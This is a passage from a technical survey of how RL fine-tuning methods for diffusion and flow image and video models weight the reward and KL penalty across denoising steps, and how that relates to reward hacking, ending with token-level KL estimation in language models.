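He et al. measured how much each step affects the reward by running the sampler deterministically except at one step. They drew 24 images for each of 200 prompts and recorded the standard deviation of PickScore. The standard deviation was highest when the random step was one of the first three and close to zero when that step was near the end. Under a uniform KL coefficient, the optimal divergence at a step is roughly proportional to the variance of the value there, so for this reward most of the divergence should fall on the early steps.

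The TempFlow-GRPO algorithm uses the same idea to assign credit. It follows the deterministic sampler to a chosen step, takes six random steps from there, and finishes each branch deterministically. Any difference in reward among the six images must come from the chosen step. The algorithm repeats this for four starting noises per prompt, which gives 24 images, the same group size as Flow-GRPO, and computes advantages only among branches with the same starting noise. It then multiplies the reward term by a weight proportional to $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, scaled to average 1 over the steps.

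On their own, the noise weights would make the implied penalty coefficient nine times as high at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. But computing advantages within each set of branches divides the reward by its spread at that step, which amplifies steps that hardly affect the reward. He et al. found that this spread closely follows the noise level, so the noise weights largely undo the division. Relative to the original reward, the full method's implied coefficient is probably close to uniform across timesteps.

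On GenEval, the benchmark of object counts, positions and colors used in the Flow-GRPO experiments, TempFlow-GRPO reached 0.95 after about 2,000 updates, while Flow-GRPO needed about 5,600. At 3,800 updates, TempFlow-GRPO scored 0.97 and Flow-GRPO 0.88. In an ablation at 1,200 updates, noise weighting raised the score from 0.82 to 0.92, while branching added about 0.05 and grouping by starting noise about 0.02. Branching makes sampling take several times more compute, but at high resolution TempFlow-GRPO still matched Flow-GRPO's final score in a third to half of the training time.

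TempFlow-GRPO also had a lower KL loss than Flow-GRPO throughout training. Together with the higher reward, this suggests a better trade-off between reward and divergence, but He and colleagues don't compare the methods at equal reward. The two KL losses are also computed on different states, since TempFlow-GRPO reaches each branching point deterministically while Flow-GRPO adds noise at every step.

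*PCPO* (Lee and Ye, 2025) starts from a different principle, that the credit a step receives should be proportional to its length. For flow models, it reweights the reward term so that a multiple of $\Delta t$ replaces $w_t$. Under Flow-GRPO's schedule, the required weight is proportional to $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, as in TempFlow-GRPO. The two rules differ for other samplers. With a constant noise level of 0.3 and equal steps, PCPO gives the reward term at $t=0.1$ about 72% of the weight it has at $t=0.9$, while TempFlow-GRPO's weighting by noise gives both steps the same weight.

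For diffusion models, Lee and Ye instead adjust the sampler's noise so that $w_t$ is the same at every step. This also changes the exact KL penalty, because a change of a given size in the predicted noise then receives the same penalty at every step. They don't discuss this side effect because their derivation leaves out the KL penalty.

In four comparisons with existing policy-gradient methods, PCPO reached a chosen reward in 20% to 29% fewer epochs. With the image model FLUX.1-dev, for example, it took 148 epochs instead of 209. Clipping also affected a smaller share of the samples.

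Lee and Ye also compared image quality at matched reward, which is more informative about reward hacking. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of a reference set. FID fell from 46.2 to 40.4 on FLUX.1-dev, and from 24.1 to 22.1 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained for an aesthetic score with the larger of two batch sizes. Diversity improved in the second case but not on FLUX.1-dev. The images therefore deteriorated less for the same proxy reward. However, FID doesn't measure divergence from the reference model, and these results don't show at which steps the models diverged.

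### One loss for many methods

Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, show that many of these methods minimize a common loss. They write it in terms of the score $s$, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images, which carries the same information as the velocity:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[C_1(t)\Big(\|s_\theta-(s_{\mathrm{ref}}+\gamma_t\hat\Psi_t)\|^2+C_2(t)\,\|s_\theta-s_{\mathrm{old}}\|^2\Big)\Big]$$

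The guidance $\hat\Psi_t$ estimates $\nabla V_t/\beta$, the correction that would turn the reference model into the optimal one. The gradient of the loss has three terms. The guidance term pulls the model towards higher reward, the reference penalty pulls it back towards $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the trust-region term keeps it near $s_{\mathrm{old}}$, the model from before the update. For GRPO, the reduction relies on an approximation that is accurate when each update is small.

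Only $\gamma_t$ changes the balance between guidance and the reference penalty, so it moves the optimum. The factor $C_1$ scales guidance, the reference penalty and the trust region together, so it affects only how fast the model trains, at least for a flexible model. The trust region slows each update but has no effect once training has converged, because the old and new models are then the same.

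Lee and colleagues measure how strongly a method emphasizes each timestep with an influence measure $h(t)$, the total factor multiplying the reward gradient, in units of the network's output. For GRPO, $h(t) = \frac{1}{2}\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\,w_t$. The measure includes $C_1$ but not the penalty strength, so a large $h(t)$ means the reward pushes strongly at that step, but it doesn't necessarily mean a large divergence at the end of training.

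The table compares $h$ with the implied penalty coefficient $\beta/\gamma_t$ for three kinds of methods. VGG-Flow uses the gradient of the reward. All values are relative to $t=0.5$ and assume equal steps and Flow-GRPO's noise schedule. They leave out TempFlow-GRPO's division by the spread of rewards at each step.

| Method | $h$ at $t=0.9$ | $h$ at $t=0.1$ | Implied coefficient at $t=0.9$ | Implied coefficient at $t=0.1$ |
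|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TempFlow-GRPO and PCPO | 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 3 |
| VGG-Flow | 0.04 | 3.2 | 225 | 0.03 |

VGG-Flow's implied coefficient is 6,561 times as high at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$. Its constant velocity anchor contributes a factor of 81, and multiplying the reward gradient by $(1-t)^2$ contributes another factor of 81. Since VGG-Flow samples deterministically, these figures again describe what its weights would correspond to under a random sampler.

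### Why the two kinds of methods emphasize opposite ends

Like the discounted method of Kang, Lee and colleagues, VGG-Flow predicts the clean image in a single step, scores it, and differentiates the score. At high noise, the prediction is a blurry average whose reward can differ greatly from the average reward of the possible images, so the gradient can point in the wrong direction. These methods therefore give the gradient less weight at high-noise steps. VGG-Flow and a similar method, Residual ∇-DB, also train a second network to correct the error, but Lee and colleagues found that the network's output was negligible.

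Sampling-based methods such as GRPO avoid that bias because they finish the image before scoring it. They do suffer from random error, which is worst at low-noise steps, where a tiny perturbation barely affects the reward. So they do better when they emphasize high-noise steps.

Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where they could calculate the correct guidance. The one-jump gradient was badly biased at high noise, while finishing the sample gave unbiased guidance but needed many more samples. With a limited budget, looking only part of the way ahead could give a more accurate estimate than finishing the sample, despite the bias.

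Both kinds of weights compensate for unreliable estimates of the reward's gradient, but not for errors in the reward itself. A schedule chosen to make learning stable might therefore loosen the implied penalty at timesteps where the proxy reward is wrong, or tighten it there only by chance.

### Redesigned schedules and their reward–KL curves

Lee and colleagues used this analysis to redesign several methods. In most cases, they compared how much reward the old and new versions gained at a given divergence. HPSv2.1 in the table is a version of the human preference score HPSv2.

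| Model and reward | Main change | Speed | Reward at equal divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, aesthetic score | TempFlow-GRPO with more branches at low-noise steps, none at the last step, and more even clipping | Faster | Comparable |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | TempFlow-GRPO with branches at the first four steps only | 0.97 about five times sooner | No comparison |
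| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | PCPO with four branches at every tenth step | Faster | Better |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, HPSv2.1 | VGG-Flow with gradients from the finished image and more weight at high noise | Faster | Competitive, using a different measure |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2.1 | Residual ∇-DB with the same two changes | Faster | Competitive |

The first two redesigns move computation in opposite directions. For the aesthetic score, Lee and colleagues increased the number of branches from four at the noisiest step to ten at the second-to-last, because the gradient estimates were least reliable at low noise. For GenEval, they put all the branches in the early steps, because those steps settle which objects appear and where, which is mainly what GenEval checks. They took the GenEval baseline from a published figure instead of rerunning it, so they have no divergence to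 compare.

For the aesthetic score, reallocating the branches increased speed but left the trade-off between reward and divergence roughly unchanged. The trade-off improved for PCPO, but the redesign also replaced a single random continuation with four at the steps it trained on and added a small penalty at other steps. Less random drift could explain the improvement even if the new placement had no benefit.

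An ablation of the last two redesigns supports this reading. Giving more weight to high-noise steps while keeping the old, biased gradient produced slower learning and a worse trade-off than combining that weighting with the finished image's gradient. More accurate guidance was therefore an essential part of the gain. The KL is infinite for a deterministic sampler, so for VGG-Flow, Lee and colleagues instead measured the squared change in each step's mean. At equal drift by this measure, the original version with its correction network did slightly better than the redesign but used about twice the memory.

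All these curves sum divergence over the steps, so they can't show whether a redesign changed the divergence profile as its weights imply.

Lee and colleagues say that their redesigns don't eliminate reward hacking. On GenEval, PickScore stayed stable during training. In the three experiments with HPSv2.1, images were at least as diverse as the baseline's at a given reward, as measured by DreamSim, a learned metric of visual similarity. The researchers conclude that more aggressive reward hacking doesn't explain the gains, but that the results don't establish robustness to a wrong reward. Their caution is fair because PickScore is itself a proxy and diverse images can still share a defect.

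### Hidden weights in prediction losses

Some online methods avoid random samplers. They take a finished image, add noise to it at randomly chosen levels, and compare how well the current and previous models predict the original. If the current model's error is lower, they treat the image as having become more probable. The justification is that these errors are closely related to the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable lower bound on the log-probability of an image.

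Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timestep Weighting* that the choice of what to predict also sets the weight of the reward at each noise level. They place noise at $t=0$ and data at $t=1$, but the conversions between prediction targets are the same ones used earlier for penalties on prediction differences. With noise at $t=1$ instead, a clean-image loss multiplies the squared velocity error by $t^2$, so an error at $t=0.9$ counts 81 times as much as the same error at $t=0.1$. A noise loss reverses this weighting. Among existing methods, FPO predicts noise, FPO++ predicts velocity and V-GRPO predicts the clean image.

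Giving a timestep more weight in the reward signal strengthens the reward's influence on the model at that step, whereas more weight in a KL penalty would keep the model closer to the original. The loss Ma and colleagues used for images has clipping but no penalty for diverging from the original model, so nothing fixes a balance between reward and divergence. The weights determine only at which timesteps the updates are strongest.

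The experiment fine-tuned a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs in ten categories, using weights of the form $t^{2(1-\alpha)}$. $\alpha=0$ gives the clean-image loss, $\alpha=1$ gives the velocity loss, and negative values put still more emphasis on high noise. Every version was rescaled to have the same typical loss at the start, to separate the shape of the schedule from its overall strength.

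Four of the six rewards were for images of cars. Two used different pretrained networks to score whether an image looked like a car, one also required red in a particular region, and one required fine red texture there. These four generally rose highest when training emphasized high noise even more than the clean-image loss does. The other two, for matching the edge statistics of real images and for drawing a handwritten seven, did best with a weighting close to that of the clean-image loss. The texture and edge results suggest that a reward for fine detail does not necessarily need most of its training at low noise.

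Changing the overall strength of the loss left the best schedule unchanged for four rewards. For the texture and handwritten-seven rewards, the best schedule depended on the strength, so a developer would need to tune the two together.

The best weighting also differed by task for simulated robots that learned to move from scratch. Acrobot, Walker and Cartpole did better with more emphasis on high noise than their original losses provide. Spot, a four-legged robot, did best with its original velocity loss or slightly more emphasis on low noise.

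Ma and colleagues propose that the best weighting depends on the gap between what the model already does and what the reward favors, so it changes as training closes that gap. They measured whether the gradients at each noise level pointed in the same direction across independent batches. In successful image fine-tuning, the gradients agreed at only some noise levels, and the useful signal gradually moved towards middle and low noise. In robots learning from scratch, the gradients agreed broadly at first and less so later.

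They then tested schedules that change during training. For images, shifting from high noise towards low noise beat the best fixed schedule they had tried on three rewards: fine red texture, one of the two car rewards, and the handwritten seven. For the seven, velocity weighting worked poorly when used from the start but helped after a period of high-noise training. For robots, the reverse order beat the best fixed schedules on Acrobot and Walker.

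If a developer added a constant KL penalty to such a schedule, the final weights would determine the optimum. Reducing the reward weight at high noise would raise the implied KL coefficient there, so long enough training would undo part of the early change in layout. The divergence profile would then depend on both the schedule and when training stopped.

These experiments compare the highest validation reward each run reached, measured with the same proxy reward the model was trained to increase. They show that a poor schedule can leave a model with much less proxy reward than it could have reached. Comparing reward hacking would also require an independent measure of quality, with runs matched on proxy reward or divergence.

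## Which denoising steps produce reward hacking in image and video models

Researchers must detect reward hacking before they can identify which denoising steps cause it, and the common measures detect different symptoms.

### What hacking looks like and how researchers measure it

Each learned reward has its own biases. Shen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, report that HPSv2 favors reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Such scorers also tend to prefer smooth images with little detail. (The paper on identity-preserving video is by Shen, Jiang and colleagues.)

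Checkable rewards lead to other failures. *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for rendering requested text. As training went on, lettering filled more of each image, and the model neglected the rest of the scene. In the same paper, fine-tuning FLUX.1-dev with DanceGRPO, which is closely related to Flow-GRPO but keeps the noise level constant, produced images with horizontal and vertical stripes. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DanceGRPO made videos from the Cosmos2.5 model over-colored and over-stylized, while Flow-GRPO made them blurry and jittery.

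The easiest way to check for reward hacking is to score the outputs with reward models not used in training, but these models can miss flaws that people notice. When Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2.1 with DanceGRPO, the DeQA quality score rose from 4.29 to 4.35, but the share of images that human annotators rated excellent overall fell from 5.3% for the original model to 3.7% for the fine-tuned one.

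A scorer that rates one image at a time also can't detect a loss of variety. When Wang and colleagues trained a model on PickScore, its average on three held-out scores rose 16%, but it generated nearly identical faces from different random seeds, often on distorted bodies. Researchers measure variety by generating many images for the same prompt and averaging the differences between them.

Ye and colleagues also suggest monitoring a fine-tuned model's ordinary denoising loss, because its outputs are mostly hacked when that loss rises by more than 10%.

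### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium using Flow-GRPO's method, with and without a KL penalty. (TempFlow-GRPO is by He, Fu et al.) The text-rendering runs lasted 600 updates and the GenEval runs 2,000. Training did not use PickScore or HPSv3, a newer human-preference score. Diversity is the average difference between images for the same prompt.

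| Training task | $\beta$ | Score on the task | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.58 text, 0.63 GenEval | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text rendering | 0 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text rendering | 0.01 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| GenEval | 0.01 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |

All four runs leave out GRPO's usual division of advantages by the group's standard deviation. That division amplifies tiny, often meaningless differences when all the images in a group have similar rewards. Leaving it out alone raised HPSv3 slightly, from 6.73 to 6.91, in the unpenalized GenEval run.

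The penalized models kept the original model's quality and nearly all of its diversity, but they also learned less in the same number of updates, so part of the difference could come from optimizing the proxy less. In Liu and colleagues' original Flow-GRPO experiment, however, longer training brought the penalized model to the same GenEval score as the unpenalized one, and its DeQA score still fell far less. DeQA can miss mild hacking, but the unpenalized model's drop was too large to dismiss.

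The penalty also slows useful learning. In a counting task with one to nine objects, He and colleagues reached 77% accuracy without a penalty, 56% with $\beta=0.01$ and 41% with $\beta=0.04$. If hacking came mainly from a few steps, a developer could relax the penalty at the other steps and regain some of the lost learning speed.

### Training only the early or the late steps

Methods that use the reward's gradient usually train only the late denoising steps, because predicting the final output in a single step is inaccurate at high noise, and backpropagating through many steps is unstable and takes a lot of memory and compute.

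Shen and colleagues avoid both problems with a method called Direct-Align. It takes a finished image $x_0$ and adds known noise $x_1$ to get $x_t$. To recover a clean image for scoring, it uses the model's noise prediction $\hat x_1$ to remove a small amount $\delta$ of the noise, and the known noise to remove the rest. In the notation used here for flow models,

$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\delta\,\hat x_1-(t-\delta)\,x_1}{1-t}=x_0+\delta\,(v-\hat v)$$

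where $v$ is the true velocity and $\hat v$ the predicted one. With a fixed $\delta$, a given change in the predicted velocity changes the scored image equally at every noise level. In a one-jump prediction, $t$ takes the place of $\delta$, so the same change has nine times the effect at $t=0.9$ as at $t=0.1$. Direct-Align therefore allows a fairly even comparison between early and late steps.

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of FLUX.1-dev on PickScore, one on the noisiest quarter of noise levels, one on the least noisy quarter, and one on all of them. For each of 200 randomly chosen prompts, annotators looked at one image from each version, judged whether any was too saturated, too smooth or lacking in detail, and marked the worst one as hacked. The version trained only on low-noise steps had a significantly higher hacking rate. Training on all noise levels still produced considerable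 hacking, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the low-noise steps it includes.

This is the most direct evidence that late steps matter, but the question put to annotators favored that answer, because it asked about saturation, smoothness and missing detail, which arise mostly in late steps. Annotators could also have missed a model that gave every image the same composition, because they saw only one of its images per prompt.

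The comparison also doesn't match the three models on PickScore or divergence, so late-step training may simply have changed the model more. Training used no KL penalty, and an exact one would have restrained the late-step model most.

Training earlier steps wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking in Shen and colleagues' main experiment, where every method used HPSv2.1 as the reward. The full version of Direct-Align trains early steps as well as late ones and gives the late ones less weight. ReFL, an older method, sends the gradient through a single late step. Five annotators rated each model's image for each of 500 prompts.

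| Model | HPSv2.1 | Realism rated excellent | Rated excellent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original FLUX.1-dev | 0.289 | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Direct-Align | 0.294 | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| SRPO | 0.289 | 38.9% | 29.4% |

Direct-Align did better than ReFL by a margin small enough to be chance, and both did worse than the original model. The large improvement came with SRPO, which combines Direct-Align with a different reward. SRPO scores each image twice, once with words for a wanted quality such as realism added to the prompt and once with words for an unwanted quality, and uses the difference as the reward. This cancels out any bias that raises both scores equally, such as a preference for red.

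SRPO also applies the two scores at different timesteps, but applying them together gave only slightly less realism and texture. The change in the reward therefore mattered much more than the change in timing. Some of the gain comes from steering the model towards realism, which the annotators were rating, rather than from less hacking.

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) also compared the effects of training different denoising steps, and measured diversity. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 20 denoising steps and no KL penalty, using CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, as the reward. At comparable reward, updating any five steps preserved more diversity than updating all 20. In a second comparison, where both versions also branched the denoising paths, updating steps from anywhere in generation preserved more diversity than updating the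 same number of late steps.

They explain the first result by how strongly the sampler squeezes different starting noises towards similar images. The logarithm of the sampler's volume change was −25,963 after sparse updates and −27,568 after updates to every step, so the sparse version squeezed less. However, they measured this at equal compute, so the sparse version may just have changed less overall.

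Their diversity measure, the Inception Score, also rewards images that a classifier can recognize easily, so it mixes variety with quality. In Uehara and colleagues' DNA experiment, training only the late steps gave a slightly higher true reward than training every step, so late-only training isn't always worse.

The complete iADD method starts with five denoising steps per update and increases to 20. It also drops unpromising paths and branches promising ones. On prompts about animals doing human activities, adding these techniques to GRPO gave a CLIPScore of 0.413 and an Inception Score of 1.294, compared with 0.389 and 1.275 for DanceGRPO. iADD achieves this better trade-off without a KL penalty, but the choice of steps is only one of several changes.

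### Damage at both ends of generation

Wang and colleagues trace hacking in Flow-GRPO to a failure of PPO's clipping, which takes effect when the ratio $\rho_t$ between a step's probabilities under the new and previous versions of the model passes an upper or lower limit. For a Gaussian step,

$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta t}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}}$$

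where $\Delta\mu$ is the old mean minus the new one and $\epsilon$ is the noise in the sample. The first term is minus the KL divergence between the two versions at that step, so a typical ratio is slightly below 1. The second term varies most at low-noise steps, where $\sigma_t$ is small.

In their Flow-GRPO runs, the ratio never rose above the upper clipping limit. It often fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step. Clipping therefore did not restrain updates towards high-reward images.

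GRPO-Guard removes the first term and multiplies the rest by $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$, so that the same limits work at every noise level. It also divides the loss by $\Delta t$. These changes reduced the difference in gradient size between steps from a factor of about 20 to about 2.5.

Wang and colleagues compared the methods after the same number of updates without a KL penalty, when the proxy scores were nearly equal. The quality score in the table is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, with the original model set to 1. The baseline is Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev.

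| Model and reward | Proxy, baseline | Proxy, GRPO-Guard | Quality, baseline | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, text rendering | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, text rendering | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

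People who compared 100 pairs of images also clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's image quality on the GenEval and text-rendering tasks. But on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GRPO-Guard used only a third of Flow-GRPO's learning rate, which could itself have reduced the damage to image quality.

GRPO-Guard changes both the clipping and the relative influence of the steps, and an ablation on text rendering helps separate their effects. TempFlow-GRPO's noise weighting gives the steps almost the same relative gradient sizes as GRPO-Guard's rescaled ratio. But the quality score collapsed sooner with the noise weighting than in plain Flow-GRPO, and held up much better with the rescaled ratio. Effective clipping therefore probably explains more of the improvement than the balance between steps.

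Wang and colleagues also looked for the steps where a hacked model goes wrong by comparing its one-step predictions of the clean image with the original model's. At high noise, the hacked model already predicted a simple layout with only the main subjects, such as a dog and a table, and no surroundings. At low noise, it could no longer refine details and left noise and artifacts in the finished image.

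This suggests damage throughout generation, but the late steps of a hacked model start from images that its early steps have already changed. One could separate the effects of the early and late steps by running the hacked model for the early steps and the original model for the late ones, and then the reverse.

The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the new clipping with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.04) on the text-rendering task. The penalty greatly slowed Flow-GRPO. GRPO-Guard learned much faster, and combining it with the penalty gave better results than Flow-GRPO with the penalty. The comparison used only one coefficient, so a weaker KL penalty might do as well as the clipping.

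### Moving the penalty between steps

Direct-Align, iADD and GRPO-Guard all change how strongly the reward affects each step. Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, also restrict a penalty to one part of generation. They divide generation into three stages, using the signal-to-noise ratio and the rate at which the predicted image's match to the prompt changes:

- Early steps earn a reward for moving away from the starting noise.
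- Middle steps earn the preference reward, plus a bonus for variety.
- Late steps pay a penalty equal to half the squared difference between the predicted clean image and the original model's output for the same prompt.

Yan and colleagues don't use the preference reward in the early stage because they consider it too weakly linked to those steps. They prove that uncertainty about the final image is highest at the start and shrinks during generation. But a step's influence depends on how much uncertainty it removes rather than how much remains. In the TempFlow-GRPO experiment, randomness in the first three steps changed PickScore the most. Early choices can matter a lot and still be hard to learn from, because the final reward also depends on all the random steps that follow.

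They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 for an aesthetic score with several methods and stopped each one near a score of 6.0. The staged method had an FID of 49, compared with 95 for DDPO, the plain policy-gradient method it builds on, and 63 for DPOK, which has a KL penalty. The staged method also ranked first or second on all 12 other measures. B²-DiffuRL, which concentrates on late steps and branches its denoising paths, had a similar FID of 53, so an emphasis on late steps doesn't necessarily ruin image quality.

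An ablation with PickScore as the reward tested the late penalty separately. Using it alongside the other two stages raised the CLIP score from 0.241 to 0.244 and the Inception Score from 23.5 to 23.9. Using it with only the middle stage's preference reward and variety bonus also raised the CLIP score, from 0.239 to 0.244, but lowered the Inception Score from 22.6 to 22.2. Yan and colleagues didn't try the same penalty at early or middle steps, so it's unclear from the ablation whether late steps are the best place for it.

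In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues' video models hacked the reward when the KL weight was low at high-noise steps. This suggests that early steps produce the hacking, the opposite of the Direct-Align result. However, the weight in a DPO loss also scales the learning signal, so the weaker penalty may not be the cause. In another earlier experiment, Beyler and Bach changed only the penalty and got the best results with a high weight at early steps, but they used small problems with no proxy reward that could be hacked.

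None of these experiments holds the total KL fixed while moving it between steps. A direct test would train two models to the same total KL, one with higher penalty coefficients at early steps and the other at late steps. People could then compare the models' image quality, and a diversity measure could check for repeated layouts. The two models would probably differ in proxy reward, so a second comparison at equal proxy reward would also be useful.

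### Changing the penalty without moving it between steps

Several methods reduce hacking by changing which images or distributions the penalty applies to. GARDO, a method by He and colleagues, applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious. For each image in a batch, it calculates the share of other images that score lower on the proxy reward, then subtracts the average share that score lower on two other scorers, an aesthetic score and ImageReward. A large difference suggests that the image's proxy reward is too high. Penalizing only the most suspicious images, about 10% of them, was enough to prevent the worst hacking.

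GARDO uses $\beta=0.04$ for those images, an average of about 0.004 over the batch. It also replaces the reference model with the current model whenever the divergence grows too large or after a set number of updates.

On GenEval, these two changes gave a task score of 0.95, an HPSv3 score of 8.61 and a diversity of 20.0. That recovers about 60% of the HPSv3 score and 70% of the diversity lost in the unpenalized run in the earlier table. Adding a bonus for good images that differ from the rest of their group raised the HPSv3 score to 9.27 and diversity to 25.0. The main comparison has no run with a uniform coefficient of 0.004, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing suspicious images.

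Ye and colleagues argue that the standard KL penalty has a more basic flaw. It compares the fine-tuned and reference models on noisy images from the fine-tuned model. As training continues, these images become unlike the reference model's training data, which makes its predictions, and therefore the penalty, unreliable. In one Flow-GRPO run with $\beta=0.1$, the KL leveled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in the videos later. This is consistent with their explanation, but divergence could also have shifted between denoising steps without changing the total KL.

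Ye and colleagues' alternative, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL), replaces the KL penalty with the ordinary denoising loss on real videos or on saved samples from the original model. This corresponds to reversing the KL divergence so that the data distribution comes first, which penalizes the model for failing to cover the data. They prove that the optimum is still the tilted distribution if the reward is transformed in a particular way.

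In practice, DDRL omits the reward transformation that its proof assumes, so the proof doesn't cover the algorithm as run. With the untransformed reward, the exact optimum would keep more of the reference distribution's low-reward outputs than the tilted distribution does. DDRL also drops the theoretical weights on the denoising steps, so it has no specially designed schedule for weighting them.

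In tests of DDRL on versions of Cosmos2.5 with 2 billion and 14 billion parameters, using two video rewards, 15 researchers made about 9,600 blind comparisons. They preferred DDRL to the original model, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO in every setting. For text-to-video with the smaller model, DanceGRPO had the higher reward (0.715 compared with 0.604), but DDRL won the vote by 10.5 percentage points. Text alignment, one component of that reward, fell by 16% under DanceGRPO even though the average rose.

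DDRL beat Flow-GRPO by 22 points in the vote on text rendering with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its text accuracy was slightly lower (0.823 versus 0.845), so less optimization may explain a small part of its advantage.

Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, start from the gap between path and output divergence. They keep a velocity anchor, but add a reward based on the distribution of finished images. One version gives each image $x$ the extra reward

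$$\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi}\|x-x'\|^b-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\|x-y\|^b,\qquad 0<b<2$$

The first term rewards an image for differing from the current model's other images for the same prompt, which discourages repetition. The second penalizes it for being far from the original model's images.

Passaro and colleagues compared models at equal task reward, with three training runs per setting and 64 images per prompt. Their baseline, RAM, trains the model on its own images, weighted by advantage, and uses a velocity anchor as the penalty. At a GenEval score of 0.95, raising the anchor's coefficient from 1 to 3 increased DreamSim diversity from 0.163 to 0.184. With a coefficient of 4, the model no longer reached 0.95.

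The extra reward went beyond that limit. At a GenEval score of 0.96, RAM's diversity was 0.174. The version above reached 0.196, which is 13% higher, and its images were also closer to the original model's. The largest increase, 29%, came from a version that rewards DreamSim diversity directly. It reached 0.225, still about a quarter below the original model's 0.302. DreamSim is a less independent test of this version. Passaro and colleagues measured diversity with a different image encoder from the one used in training, but both encoders belong to DreamSim and predict the same kind of human similarity judgment.

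## How the token-level penalty is computed in language models

For text, the per-step divergences add up exactly to the divergence of the whole output. But two training programs with the same $\beta$ and the same logged total KL can constrain different tokens, because developers estimate the penalty and add it to training in different ways.

### A score at the end and a charge at every token

In the usual method, the reward model scores the whole response, and the last token receives that score. Every token also receives a penalty for diverging from the reference model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* established this method in 2019, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* followed it a year later. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) describe it token by token in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*.

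The exact charge would need both models' probabilities for the entire vocabulary at every position, which takes a lot of memory. Developers therefore use only the token that the model drew:

$$r_t=-\beta\,\delta_t+\begin{cases}r(x,y)&\text{at the last token}\\0&\text{elsewhere}\end{cases}\qquad \delta_t=\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The log-ratio $\delta_t$ is negative when the fine-tuned model gives the token a lower probability than the reference model does, so some tokens receive a small bonus. The average of $\delta_t$ over many draws equals the per-step divergence.

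Small changes to this estimate can shift the penalty between tokens. According to *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023), the preference-training framework AlpacaFarm clamps negative values to zero to reduce noise. Suppose the reference model chooses between two tokens 50/50. If the fine-tuned model chooses 90/10, the true divergence is 0.37 and the clamped estimate averages 0.53. If it chooses 51/49, the true divergence is 0.0002 and the clamped estimate averages 0.01, 50 times too high. Clamping therefore shifts the penalty towards tokens where the models almost agree.

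### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

A policy gradient multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the rewards that come after it. If the penalty is part of the reward, token $t$ therefore carries the charge

$$\beta\sum_{s\ge t}\delta_s$$

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this gives the correct gradient of the total KL. Penalties from earlier tokens drop out because a token can't affect what came before it.

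GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss rather than to the reward. It computes a KL estimate at each token and differentiates that estimate directly, treating the preceding tokens as fixed. As in DPOK and Flow-GRPO, the resulting gradient omits the current token's effect on later divergence.

Suppose a response has three tokens. The first is A or B, and both models pick each half the time. After A, the reference model chooses each remaining token from two equally likely options, while the fine-tuned model gives those options probabilities of 90% and 10%. After B, the two models have the same probabilities. Choosing A therefore leads to a KL divergence of 0.74 nats over the last two tokens, even though the models agree on the probabilities for the first.

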